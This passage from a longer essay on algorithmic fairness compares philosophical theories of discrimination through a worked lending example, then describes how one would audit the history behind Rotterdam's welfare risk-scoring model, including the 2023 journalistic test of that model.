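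Kasirzadeh's example is Mandy, a single mother with a low-paid job. A technology company moves to her city, its well-paid staff buy up homes, and her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent. She applies for a loan from a bank that uses the company's algorithm. The algorithm satisfies a fairness metric and gives her the maximum amount, but she will probably sink into debt because she still cannot afford the rent. Kasirzadeh concludes that the fairness of the loan decision is "largely beside the point".

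This claim is too strong, because Mandy would have had a further complaint if the bank had refused her for being a single mother, and Kasirzadeh accepts elsewhere that metrics and structural analysis complement each other. A bank could also notice part of the problem without a theory of structure, by predicting whether a loan would leave the borrower better off, although changing what it predicts would not make the rent affordable.

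Young's forward-looking account of responsibility also affects what an audit is for. Young assigns responsibility according to people's power, privilege, interest in changing the situation and ability to organise. A bank could therefore have a duty to help reduce a housing shortage even if no one had established that its own officers caused it. Young adds that a remedy requires considerable knowledge of how people's actions and institutions' rules combine to produce injustice, which is a reason to study institutions, but mainly as they work now.

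### What an auditor would look for at each level

*A broader view of discrimination*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, divides discrimination into three levels, using a classification from sociology. The examples below come from the chapter, and the last column applies them to the company whose managers labelled applicants "suitable" or "unsuitable".

| Level | Example | What an auditor of the hiring files would look for |
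|---|---|---|
| Structural: how society is organised | Property taxes fund schools, so richer areas have better-funded ones | Which applicants had access to the schools and colleges that the managers valued |
| Organisational: an institution's rules and routines | A firm recruits through its employees' acquaintances | How the company advertised jobs and who could apply |
| Interpersonal: individuals' attitudes and beliefs | People in a field believe that success takes innate brilliance, and associate brilliance with men | Interview notes, written evaluations and differences between managers |

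The strongest case for a practice audit is at the organisational level. The chapter cites an observational study of mostly white firms, in which recruiting through employees rather than newspaper advertisements reduced the probability of hiring a Black person by nearly 75%. People who never hear of a job do not apply, so they do not appear in the hiring files, and an auditor would have to ask how the company used to recruit. The company could also fix this problem by itself, whereas it could not change how the state funds schools.

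At the interpersonal level, the same pattern can have more than one explanation. A 2015 study found fewer women in academic fields whose members believe that success depends on brilliance. It did not determine whether people in those fields discriminated against women or whether women had absorbed the stereotype that they lack brilliance and chosen other subjects. An auditor who found few women in a company's files would face the same uncertainty, and interview notes could help explain only what happened to the women who applied.

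The chapter also shows how much the chosen level can change a conclusion. A study of more than a million Uber drivers, whose authors included current and former Uber employees, found that women earned 7% less per hour than men. Differences in where people drove, how much experience they had, and how fast they drove explained the gap. The study found no contribution from discrimination by riders or by the algorithm that assigns trips.

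Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept the numbers but argue that all three factors could involve discrimination. Women had less experience partly because they left the platform more often, possibly after harassment by riders. They were less likely to drive in lucrative areas that were also less safe. They might have received worse ratings if they had driven as aggressively as men. The chapter offers these as possibilities and does not test them. Interviews with women who had stopped driving might show whether harassment was a reason, which trip records could not.

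The chapter's advice is to use such findings without waiting for agreement on what discrimination is. Uber could make harassment easier to report and warn drivers who speed, whether or not the gap in earnings counts as discrimination. This is sensible when a remedy is inexpensive and few people would object to it. A bank deciding whether to approve fewer people from one group would find it harder to act without a definition of discrimination.

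### Which differences are wrongful

The main difficulty for the institutional account is that social practices influence almost every trait a decision-maker might consider. Unequal schools affect who becomes a surgeon, but few people would say that a hospital discriminates by hiring only qualified surgeons. If acting on a trait that unjust practices have shaped were always discrimination, hardly any selection would be acceptable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recognise this, saying that acting on sex is not always wrongful and that one still needs a moral theory to decide when it is.

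The principle of treating like cases alike leaves open which similarities matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it. One side could demand that people who are equally likely to reoffend get the same score, and the other that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend.

Another possible standard is relevance to the task. A strength test that favours men may be justified for firefighters but not for teachers. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022) uses this example to explain US law. To apply this standard, an auditor has to know what the job involves, which usually requires no historical research. But missed payments are relevant to repayment, so relevance alone would allow a bank to refuse disabled applicants even if they had missed payments because employers would not hire them.

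Kassam and Marino propose judging the use of an algorithm by whether it perpetuates or reduces racial stratification, which fits the structural view better. The hospital algorithm that gave Black patients too little extra care would fail this standard, even though nobody intended the result. The standard is harder to apply in lending, where refusing more Black applicants can preserve a gap in wealth, but so can giving people loans that bankrupt them. It also needs some way to weigh stratification against other interests, or it would count against the hospital that hires only qualified surgeons. And it makes history less central, because it depends on the stratification that exists now and how the algorithm will affect it.

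These standards lead to different conclusions about the imaginary university. If relevance is enough, the university did nothing wrong, because each department judged men and women alike. A similar concern with stratification by sex might count against giving so few places to the subjects that women chose. If institutions should not compound an earlier injustice, the conclusion would depend on whether schools had steered girls away from maths. A practice audit could show how the university divided its places, and historians could study the schools, but the auditor would still need a moral argument to choose between the three standards.

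## Accurate data from an unjust past

Suppose 100 disabled and 100 non-disabled people apply for loans from a bank with error-free records. As in the earlier example, employers have discriminated against disabled people, so fewer of the disabled applicants have a steady work record. The bank's model uses this record but has no data on who is disabled. It gives a score of 0.9 to people with a steady record, 90% of whom would repay, and 0.4 to people with a broken one, 40% of whom would repay. The bank approves everyone with a steady record and nobody else.

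| | Non-disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Steady work record (score 0.9) | 80 | 40 |
| Broken work record (score 0.4) | 20 | 60 |
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Would repay, but the bank refuses them | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

Philosophers disagree about whether the employers' conduct affects how fair this model is. Some of their theories also require much more historical information to apply than others.

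### Judging the score alone

The model is fair by Hedden's standard, calibration within groups, because a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of repayment whether or not the applicant is disabled. His reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if the same score were evidence of different chances of repayment for different groups, the bank would be treating people differently because of their group.

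In Hedden's example, people in two rooms each have a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts how each coin will land from its label. Suppose that half the coins in room A have an 80% chance of heads and half have a 20% chance, while in room B the chances are 60% and 40%. On average, half the coins in each room land heads. If the algorithm predicts heads for every coin above 50%, it will wrongly predict heads for 20% of the coins that land tails in room A and 40% of those in room B. No algorithm could do better, and it is hard to see whom this one treats unfairly. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates. By the same reasoning, the bank would not be at fault for refusing 10% of the people in one group who would have repaid and 40% of those in the other.

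Lily Hu objects that calibration does not give a score the same meaning for everyone. The bank's score is calibrated for disabled and non-disabled people, but applicants belong to many other groups. People who left work to care for a parent, for example, might repay more often than others with gaps in their work history. Unless a score is perfectly accurate, it cannot be calibrated for every group.

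Benjamin Eva proposes a different criterion, *base rate tracking*. The difference between two groups' average scores must equal the difference between their base rates:

E(R | A=a) − E(R | A=b) = P(Y=1 | A=a) − P(Y=1 | A=b),

where E(R | A=a) is the average score in group a. The bank's average scores are 0.8 and 0.6, which match the repayment rates. Any score that is calibrated as a probability will pass, because its average in each group equals the base rate.

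The criterion matters when a score corresponds to the same outcome rate in two groups but does not equal that rate. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of people who score 0.9 reoffend and 40% of people who score 0.1 do. If 90% of group a and 10% of group b score 0.9, and everyone else scores 0.1, the groups' average scores differ by 0.64, while their reoffending rates differ by only 0.16. *Reevaluating COMPAS* applies four measures of this kind of mismatch to the COMPAS risk tool and finds significant deviations between ethnic groups' average scores and their reoffending rates.

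Eva relies on the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people may not share this intuition, since most people think it is fair for airports to screen every passenger's bag, although some passengers pose less risk than others. A bank that added 0.2 to every disabled applicant's score would violate Eva's criterion, even if it did so to make up for employers' discrimination.

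Neither theory gives an auditor a reason to ask how employers behaved. The auditor would need correct repayment data and might have to do some historical work to get it, but only because the data might be wrong.

### Objecting to the present pattern

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, objects to decisions like the bank's but not to the predictions behind them. He argues that inequality does special damage when it follows race or sex. Employers who cannot observe someone's skills will use race to guess them, and people who expect to be turned away have less reason to acquire skills, which makes the guess more accurate. If members of the group also live and socialise mostly with each other, one person's lost job or loan leaves relatives and neighbours with less to offer one another. Stigma then reduces other people's sympathy, which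 Eidelson illustrates by contrasting how US society responded to the crack epidemic in Black communities and the opioid epidemic in white ones.

His other premise is that accurate selection keeps the pattern going, because disadvantage leaves people with fewer of the qualities that institutions select for. Even a bank that knew exactly who would repay would lend to 80 non-disabled people and only 60 disabled people. Eidelson adds that imperfect prediction makes the gap worse. Disabled people are 43% of the applicants who would repay but only 33% of those the bank approves, because disabled people who would repay more often have the work record of someone who wouldn't. (Eidelson's own cases are race and sex, and he leaves open how far the argument extends to other groups.)

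His argument does not depend on how the inequalities and stereotypes arose, which he calls the "backstory". If they had come about innocently, they would do the same harm, and there would be as much reason to reduce them. An auditor therefore needs to know how society is now and how the bank's decisions will affect it.

Predicting those effects can be difficult. Like Wachter and colleagues, Eidelson recognises that lending more to a disadvantaged group can backfire if many borrowers default. If lending more set back efforts to reduce racial inequality, his theory would favour stricter criteria, even though they produce a greater disparity. In the example with disabled applicants, approving the 60 with a broken work record would produce 24 repaid loans and 36 defaults. Whether that would help disabled people as a group depends on how much harm each default does.

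On Eidelson's theory, the refused applicant has no personal complaint. He holds that anti-discrimination law protects her because improving her position would improve the pattern, and someone equally badly off for another reason may get no protection. He recognises other reasons not to add to the burdens of people who are already badly off, but these don't single out groups such as women or Black people. A disabled woman whom the bank refused because employers had turned her away might reasonably feel that the theory overlooks a complaint of her own.

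### Performance gaps under background injustice

Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a prediction can be unjust apart from any decision based on it. By their principle, a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately worsening it for advantaged ones. The bank's model misses 40% of the disabled people who would repay. If adding records of past rent payments would identify most of them, with little loss of accuracy for everyone else, the model fails to meet the principle. If no available information would help, the model could meet it despite the gap.

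The reason for a gap also affects how serious it is. Lazar and Stone think an innocent statistical cause mitigates the injustice. The two rooms of coins have such a cause, since groups with different spreads of risk will usually have different error rates at the same threshold. Training on an unjust past makes a gap more serious, as in their example of exam invigilation software that works less well for people with darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. The bank's gap has the same arithmetic as the coins, but the spread of risk among its applicants came from employers' discrimination, so Lazar and Stone would have reason not to call its cause innocent.

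Lazar and Stone think Hedden's example seems fair only because nothing depends on the result and nobody in either room has suffered an injustice. If people played the game repeatedly for real benefits and burdens, the gap in errors between the rooms would begin to seem unfair, especially if one room's members were already oppressed. A defender of Hedden could reply that adding stakes makes the distribution of benefits unfair but leaves the predictions as fair as before. One of Lazar and Stone's practical reasons for judging predictions separately from decisions is that engineers who adjusted predictions to build their own idea of a just society might bypass the democratic process.

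To apply their principle, an auditor would have to know whether a group is systematically disadvantaged and why the model works less well for that group. General histories and present statistics can often show the disadvantage. The model's worse performance might come from the training data, the design of a camera or an institution's old procedures, so finding the cause could require an audit of historical practices.

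In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) also appeal to background injustice, but they use it to judge which cases are alike. They argue that designers must consider information about the effects of structural injustice, and that human decision-makers should respond to it with caution. Two applicants with identical work records might not be relevantly alike if one lost several jobs because of discrimination and the other lost them for often being late.

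### Making an earlier injustice worse

Hellman's *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020) argues that people have a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice, even one they had no part in. This reason applies to using accurate data, such as records of low pay caused by discrimination, as well as data that bias has made inaccurate.

Someone compounds an injustice, in Hellman's sense, when they take the injustice or its immediate effects as their reason for acting and their action deepens or entrenches the harm. Her clearest example is Amy, whose partner abuses her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely than other women to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge Amy more. The abuse then harms her financially as well as physically. Aliyah's case is less direct. She went to an unjustly underfunded school, and an employer rejects her because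 she lacks skills, without considering why she lacks them. Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility, because it chose its hiring criteria knowing that schools were unequal.

Other reasons can outweigh this duty. Hellman believes the insurer should not charge Amy more. But she accepts that it could lose customers to competitors if it spread the cost over everyone's premiums, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary. In hiring and lending, she allows that the duty might help only applicants who fall just short. The disabled applicants in the example have a 40% chance of repaying, so even a bank that took the duty seriously might refuse them.

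Features free of injustice may be hard to find. Hellman describes a lender that knows employers discriminate against Black applicants such as Darnell, so it replaces income with credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have damaged Darnell's credit and health, and men with low pay are less likely to marry. Machine learning might find better predictors, but Hellman thinks engineers would have to explicitly instruct it to look for ones that reduce the disparity.

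The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view of Hellman's, on which a trait is a proxy for race if past discrimination or injustice explains why it picks out the people it does. ZIP codes qualify because housing discrimination and segregation help explain why they correlate with race. On a rival account, a trait is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its correlation with race, so ZIP codes would not count in lending because they also reveal something about wealth. Unlike the rival account, Hellman's can't be applied using statistics alone, because it requires knowing how the correlation arose.

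Hellman limits how much historical investigation the duty not to compound injustice requires. A lender may not know whether injustice caused a correlation, but she argues that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the duty is stronger when injustice is more likely to be the cause. A lender could therefore take account of sex discrimination in pay without investigating any employers. She also leaves open the possibility of a similar duty not to compound misfortune. Her example is Brett, who grew up with a father and brother who went to prison. A parole board might keep him in prison because family criminality predicts reoffending. If the duty extends to him, the board would not need to decide whether anyone had wronged him.

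Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong. In his view, Amy's case troubles us because the insurer adds to the burdens of someone already badly off, and because it seems to accept abuse as just another variable in its calculations. He imagines a prison that uses a personality test to decide on early release. One prisoner fails because child abuse has made him more prone to violence. The prison cares only about violence, and the trait it measures would be just as relevant in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the prison owes this man what it owes anyone equally dangerous, badly off and responsible for his situation. In her reply, Hellman maintains that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong and suggests that their intuitions may simply differ.

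Other cases suggest that her duty cannot explain all objectionable discrimination. An unnecessary height requirement for a job excludes more women than men, but women's shorter average height is not the result of an injustice. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, argues that some of the appeal of her duty comes from a different duty, and that on some versions of her duty, using algorithms rarely compounds injustice.

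### Would the evidence survive in a just world?

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) develops an idea in Eidelson's remark about the personality test into a general test. It compares two ways of deciding where to send police. One uses a map of past crimes to predict where more will happen. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city and responds after someone reports a violent crime. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more stops and searches, but the crime map seems less fair. Different error rates can't fully explain this, because the map would still seem less fair if police required enough extra evidence from it to match the cameras' false positive rate.

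Loi and colleagues think the difference is in what makes the evidence informative. Their *Counterfactual Independence* test has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Determine whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without the unjust mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative about the outcome.
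4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

For crime maps, they suppose that the mechanism begins with redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. Redlining led to segregation, disinvestment, underfunded schools, scarce jobs and concentrated poverty, which led to more crime. They argue that without redlining and segregation, crime would probably be spread more evenly and the locations of past crimes would be much less useful for predicting future ones, so the map fails.

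A crime map passes the test in some places. Railway stations attract pickpockets because they are crowded, and would do so in a just society. The same applies to a series of burglaries on one street over several nights. A camera also passes, because its ability to show who was there depends on optics and would be the same in a just society, whether or not injustice caused the crime it records.

Loi and colleagues argue that ZIP codes fail as evidence of creditworthiness because they predict repayment by capturing racial differences in access to wealth. In a society without segregation or racial stratification, ZIP codes would probably no longer predict repayment.

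Their three healthcare cases concern an algorithm that allocates a scarce drug to the patients most likely to benefit.

| Reason a patient is less likely to benefit | Would it still predict less benefit in a just world? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A genetic variant changes how the body processes the drug | Yes | Pass |
| The patient has type 2 diabetes, partly because of unjust living conditions, and the drug works less well in people with diabetes | Yes, although fewer disadvantaged people would have diabetes | Pass |
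| The patient has a low income and unstable housing, and so misses appointments or cannot store the drug | No, if everyone had equal access to care | Fail |

Injustice contributes to both the diabetes and the unstable housing, but the hospital can fix only the housing problem when it allocates the drug. It could provide transport or help with storage, and a patient with unstable housing would then benefit as much as anyone else, but no such support would make the drug work better in a patient with diabetes.

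Failing the test therefore counts against *punitive* use, which imposes a burden, but in favour of *supportive* use. When evidence is informative only because of an injustice, refusing treatment leaves the injustice in place and makes the patient suffer for it, while support can remove the obstacle that made the prediction true. If past injustice has raised the risk of diabetes in some communities, that strengthens the case for using the risk data to direct preventive care there. A city could likewise use a crime map to decide where to install street lighting or fund mediation. Austria's employment service did the reverse when it gave job seekers with low scores less access to support, at least if discrimination by employers had lowered those scores. Mayson (2019) had already argued for a supportive response to risk in criminal justice.

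Loi and colleagues describe their principle as a filter that adds no restriction when evidence passes, although other moral objections may remain. A blood alcohol result passes because it depends on physiology. A court can use the result to suspend a driver's licence or to offer counselling, but passing the filter does not make punishment appropriate.

In the bank example, being disabled would fail the test as evidence of default, because it predicts default only through employers' discrimination. A broken work record would probably pass, because non-disabled people with a broken record are just as likely to default, although no employer refused them for a disability. The link between work record and default therefore seems not to depend on that injustice. Since the bank's model uses only the work record, the test would probably leave its approvals unchanged, at 80 non-disabled people and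 40 disabled people. Eidelson could object to this pattern, and Hellman to the use of a trait that discrimination caused.

### Objections to the test

Some critics of causal tests argue that race cannot be separated from its social effects. Loi and colleagues avoid this objection by imagining a change in an unjust mechanism instead of in someone's race. A critic could still say that segregation affects so much of society that nobody can coherently imagine removing it and leaving the rest in place. Loi and colleagues reply that many mechanisms, such as how a camera forms an image or how a drug acts on the body, clearly do not depend on segregation.

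It is also hard to know what a society without segregation would be like. Loi and colleagues accept this, but say the test requires only reasonable confidence based on evidence and causal theories. In a just society, witnesses would almost certainly still see suspects running from crimes, but ZIP codes probably would not predict credit risk.

That reply works for their clear examples, but less well for criminal records, one of the most common inputs to risk tools. Eidelson says that criminal history would surely still predict reoffending if injustice did not affect who acquired a record. Loi and colleagues think the link could well disappear, because people with a record often return to the unjust conditions that contributed to their first offence, and because discriminatory policing affects who has a record. Researchers could narrow this disagreement by checking, for example, whether past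 convictions predict reoffending equally well among people who return to secure jobs and housing. But these people may differ in other ways, so the comparison would not settle what would happen in a just society.

The result can also depend on which practices count as unjust. Someone who condemns redlining but sees nothing wrong with funding schools from local taxes would remove only part of the mechanism behind the crime map, and might expect crime to stay concentrated in poor areas. Loi and colleagues refer to practices "now recognized as unjust", which covers redlining and segregation but does not settle whether this way of funding schools is unjust. They offer no general rule for contested cases, so an auditor would need a moral theory to decide them. The law also limits how far back an institution may look.

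Loi and colleagues also use their test to criticise Hellman. Injustice contributed to the crimes that the cameras record, and the police response exposes innocent residents of the same neighbourhoods to further harm. Her duty therefore seems to condemn the cameras as well as the crime map, and cannot explain why the map seems worse. But the duty gives only a reason against using them, which other reasons can outweigh. Hellman could reply that the need to respond to a violent crime outweighs that reason more easily than the need to act on a forecast does. This reply would explain the difference by the urgency of the crime, whereas Loi and colleagues want to explain it by the quality of the evidence. They agree that refusing the drug to patients with diabetes compounds an injustice even though the evidence passes their test, so the test cannot replace her duty.

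Much of the history an auditor would need under these theories is outside the bank, but the bank's own files would matter in a case like Darnell's if its predatory loans had damaged his credit history. For the model that uses work records, the auditor would look for different facts under each theory.

| Theory | Question about the bank's model | Facts about the past that the auditor would have to find |
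|---|---|---|
| Hedden: calibration within groups | Does a score mean the same chance of repayment in both groups? | None, beyond correct records of who repaid |
| Eva: base rate tracking | Do average scores differ by as much as repayment rates? | None, beyond correct records of who repaid |
| Eidelson: patterned inequality | Will the decisions sustain inequality between social groups? | None, but the auditor needs present inequalities and the likely effects of lending |
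| Lazar and Stone: predictive justice | Could the model work better for disabled people, and why doesn't it? | Whether disabled people face systematic injustice, and whether it caused the model's errors |
| Hellman: compounding injustice | Does the bank deepen a wrong by acting on its effects? | Whether discrimination probably caused applicants' broken work records |
| Hellman: proxies | Why do work records correlate with disability? | Whether past injustice produced that correlation |
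| Loi and colleagues: Counterfactual Independence | Would work records still predict repayment without the injustice? | How work records came to predict repayment, and whether that mechanism was unjust |

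## How to audit the practice behind a dataset

To apply several of these theories, an auditor would have to find out how a work record, or any other fact in a file, came to predict the outcome. There is no standard procedure for this, but the job divides into five steps:

1. Name the decision that each label records.
2. Find out who made those decisions, under what rules and with what incentives.
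3. Trace where the categories in the data came from.
4. Test the past decisions for bias.
5. Decide whether to use, repair, relabel or reject the data.

Rotterdam, in the Netherlands, is a good case to work through because so much about its welfare office is public. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) explains that the model combined 315 variables into a score between 0 and 1, and that the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had their homes searched by investigators who reportedly counted toothbrushes.

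### What "fraud" meant in the files

The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, which learned from past investigations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports 12,707 of these investigations, about half of which had found a violation. Each was labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud".

The label "yes fraud" on a re-examination recorded that a consultant thought someone's benefit did not match their circumstances, whether or not the person had cheated. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a reply to a council member's questions, describes a re-examination as a periodic interview with an income consultant and says that most of the problems found are mistakes that need correcting. Fraud investigations are separate, start from a specific tip or signal, and never used the algorithm.

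Welfare recipients have to report small changes in their household or income immediately, through a process many of them do not understand. People with poor Dutch may make more mistakes on the forms, and a model could predict those mistakes correctly without revealing anything about honesty. Its predictions would then be a good reason to offer people help with the forms, but not to search their flats.

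What counts as a violation may also have changed. In an earlier random sample, the city found violations in about 21% of cases. In a letter to the council, Gemeente Rotterdam (2024) reports that 89% of re-examinations in 2023 found the benefit lawful, which leaves 11%. An auditor cannot tell from the labels alone whether recipients made fewer mistakes, consultants became more lenient, or the city chose different people.

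### How people came under investigation

An auditor also needs to know why each person is in the file, and the accounts differ on this. The city told Braun and colleagues that it had selected people through random samples, "theme" studies of a particular group, and the model itself. The journalists also list anonymous tips, which can distort the data in a way that random samples do not.

Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women have an error in their benefit. The city checks 1,000 men at random and finds 200 errors. It also checks 1,000 women, 500 at random and 500 after tips from neighbours. If half the tips are right, it finds 100 + 250 = 350 errors. The recorded error rate is then 35% for women and 20% for men, and a model trained on these records will tend to give women higher risk scores. If the data also include checks the model chose, the city has a feedback loop like the one in predictive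 policing.

Half of the people in the Rotterdam data had a violation, compared with only about a fifth of a random sample, so selection clearly affected the data as a whole. But the city declined to explain in detail how it had selected individuals, so nobody outside it knows which groups this affected. Even without that information, it is clear that young people were underrepresented, because the data included 52 people under 27 when about 880 would have matched their share of recipients. Age was the model's most influential variable, and being young raised a person's score.

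Caseworkers influenced the features as well. Pulitzer Center counts 54 variables that recorded their subjective judgments. The engineers converted some comment fields to 1 if they contained any text and 0 if they were empty, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as the opposite comment. The caseworkers' manual did not tell them that their notes would go into the model. Braun and colleagues found that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have a comment in fields such as "attitude", and that this slightly raised the score for one profile of a migrant worker. An engineer could see in the data which fields were empty, but would have to ask caseworkers why.

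### Where the categories came from

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) stud ​ies the Rotterdam variables with two methods from the humanities and social sciences. A *genealogy* traces how an institution's present norms grew out of earlier ones. A *category analysis* examines the variables' names and definitions for what they assume about people and what they leave out.

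The genealogy draws on existing histories of Dutch welfare. European welfare states long built their benefits around a male breadwinner and judged mothers on their morals. In the 1970s, publicly funded research on Surinamese and Antillean families in the Netherlands linked Black kinship, single motherhood and reliance on welfare. The historian Chelsea Schields argues that these ideas persisted in policy. Over the following decades, Dutch governments tied benefits to efforts to find work, and public debate often portrayed those who did not comply as exploiting the system. After 2001, a debate about the "failure of multiculturalism" contrasted hard-working, emancipated Dutch citizens with migrants who had supposedly failed to integrate.

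Van Schie and colleagues then looked for these ideas in a list of variables that Rotterdam alderman Richard Moti released in a public letter in 2021. The table groups some of their examples by the part of the history each seems to belong to. The numbers measure how much the model relied on each variable, with age set at 100.

| Older idea | Variables in the model |
|---|---|
| Migrants have to integrate | Days since the person received a Dutch language requirement (15.15), requirement met (4.18), spoken Dutch (3.84) |
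| Mothers need supervision | Age at first childbirth (11.17), number of children (10.85), being a woman (9.90) |
| The nuclear family is normal | Length of current relationship (12.44), married to partner (1.10), number of past unmarried partners (0.45) |
| Recipients have to look for work | Days exempt from job applications for medical reasons (13.82), psychological obstacles to work (7.33) |

They conclude that the city saw the greatest risk in women with a migration background who became mothers young and had more children than average. They also point out that the list has no variable for how much money a person received or whether the person met the legal conditions for it, and very few for anything the person did.

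The method works best on details. In 2021, the city removed the variable for being a woman but kept age at first childbirth, which it calculated as a mother's age minus that of her oldest child. A search for columns named "sex" would not find this variable, but someone who read the definitions would notice that it still singled out mothers.

The overall profile is less certain. An importance of 10.85 shows that the model used the number of children, but it doesn't show that having children raised anyone's score. Van Schie and colleagues also chose 14 of the 315 variables, and age was the only one of those among the ten most important, so a different selection might have suggested a different history.

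Welfare law offers a more ordinary explanation for some of the variables. Dutch benefits depend partly on who lives in the household, so an office has a practical reason to record partners and housemates. The law itself may reflect old ideas about the family, but in that case the engineers did not introduce them. In 2023, the foundation Algorithm Audit asked a panel of academics, ombudsman staff and an alderman from another city to judge 17 of the variables one at a time. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports that the panel accepted six, including living with a partner or housemate, and rejected eleven, including sex, postcode, low literacy and number of children. The panel was more open to using low literacy to help people with their applications.

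The panel also accepted age as a variable. It criticised the training data as unrepresentative, but its advice did not cover data quality, so its judgment about age did not depend on the 52 young people in the file. A variable can be reasonable in principle even when the records for it are too sparse to use.

### What the 2023 test found

In March 2023, Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published a test of the version the city had used in 2020 and 2021. Braun and colleagues scored the people in the training data and counted how many in each group fell in the top 10%. To isolate the effect of a single trait, they made two copies of the data, one with everyone listed as a man and the other with everyone listed as a woman, and scored both. They also changed several traits at once to create typical profiles.

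| Comparison | Chance of a high-risk score |
|---|---|
| Everyone has poor Dutch, against everyone has good Dutch | 2.2 times as high |
| Everyone is a woman, against everyone is a man | 1.25 times as high |
| A mother with money problems, against a man with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times as high |
| A migrant mother, against a single Dutch man | More than 5 times as high |

These results broadly fit the profile van Schie and colleagues describe, but some details do not. Among the real people in the data, women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, because other traits partly cancelled the effect of sex. Giving everyone one child made a high-risk score only 1.09 times as common as the 10% benchmark. People who spoke Turkish were less likely than average to be in the high-risk group. Braun and colleagues also built their profiles from traits they already knew raised the score,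 so the largest ratios partly reflect how they chose the profiles.

The city refused to release the labels, so the test could not measure how often the model was wrong about each group. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that if young parents really did make more reporting mistakes, an accurate model would give them higher scores. They add that a higher recorded rate could also come from past investigations having concentrated on that group.

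### Whether the bias was foreseeable

Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have identified these biases before it put the model into use. But they published two years after the test and had not predicted its results beforehand. A long history contains many themes, and someone who knows the result can easily pick the ones that lead to it. The same history includes suspicion of Muslim migrants after 2001, which might have led someone to predict high scores for Turkish speakers. In Amsterdam, which shares that national history, the first welfare model wrongly flagged men more often than women.

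In 2019, Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, criticised SyRI, a Dutch system that built risk profiles from people already caught committing benefits fraud. According to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019), he thought it appeared to discriminate against poor people and people with a minority background, and a trial of it in Rotterdam had ended that summer. In April 2021, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that the welfare model might produce biased results by using low literacy as a proxy. Yet Moti insisted that year that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

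The audit office's warning is good evidence that people could foresee the effect of language, which was one of the larger ones. It is weaker evidence for genealogy, because anyone who read the variable list could have had the same worry without knowing the history of Dutch welfare. It also does not show that anyone foresaw the effect on mothers.

A fair test of the method would use a model that nobody has examined. Historians of the institution would write down which groups they expect to score high, and engineers with only the model's list of variables would do the same. The predictions would have to be more specific than "migrants", which would be a safe guess for any Dutch government system. Van Schie and colleagues list eight such systems known to discriminate, and all eight involve migration background, ethnicity or nationality.

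Even without such a test, a genealogy can help an auditor decide what to measure. Rotterdam's code included a script that checked whether the model selected too many people of one sex, age, district or relationship status. The script did not check language or parenthood, and the city told Braun and colleagues that it had never used it. Someone familiar with the history would at least have suggested scoring mothers with poor Dutch as a group.

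### Outcome tests

An auditor can use an *outcome test* to check whether past decision-makers treated groups differently. The test compares how often their searches or checks succeed for each group. If police search Black drivers on weaker suspicion than white drivers, searches of Black drivers should find drugs less often. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (2001), John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd applied this test to highway searches in Maryland. Police found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers they searched, 32% of the white drivers and 11% of the Hispanic drivers. The three economists concluded that the data showed prejudice against Hispanic drivers but not against Black drivers.

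The test can mislead because it compares averages, whereas bias concerns how suspicious someone must be before officials check them. Suppose a welfare office checks everyone with at least a 30% chance of an error. If half the people checked in group A have an 80% chance and half have a 40% chance, 60% of checks find an error, but if everyone checked in group B has a 40% chance, only 40% do. The test suggests bias against group B, although the office used the same standard for both. Knowles, Persico and Todd avoid this problem by assuming that drivers carry drugs less often when police search people like them more, which evens out the chances within a group. Welfare recipients who make honest mistakes probably would not adjust this way.

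An outcome test can also lead to the opposite conclusion from a model trained on the same records. In the example with tips, 35% of checks on women found an error, compared with 20% of checks on men. Under the outcome test, this difference implies that the city needed more evidence before it checked a woman, and so was lenient towards women. The model would assign women a higher risk. An auditor has to know about the tips to judge which reading is closer to the truth.

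### Traffic stops after dark

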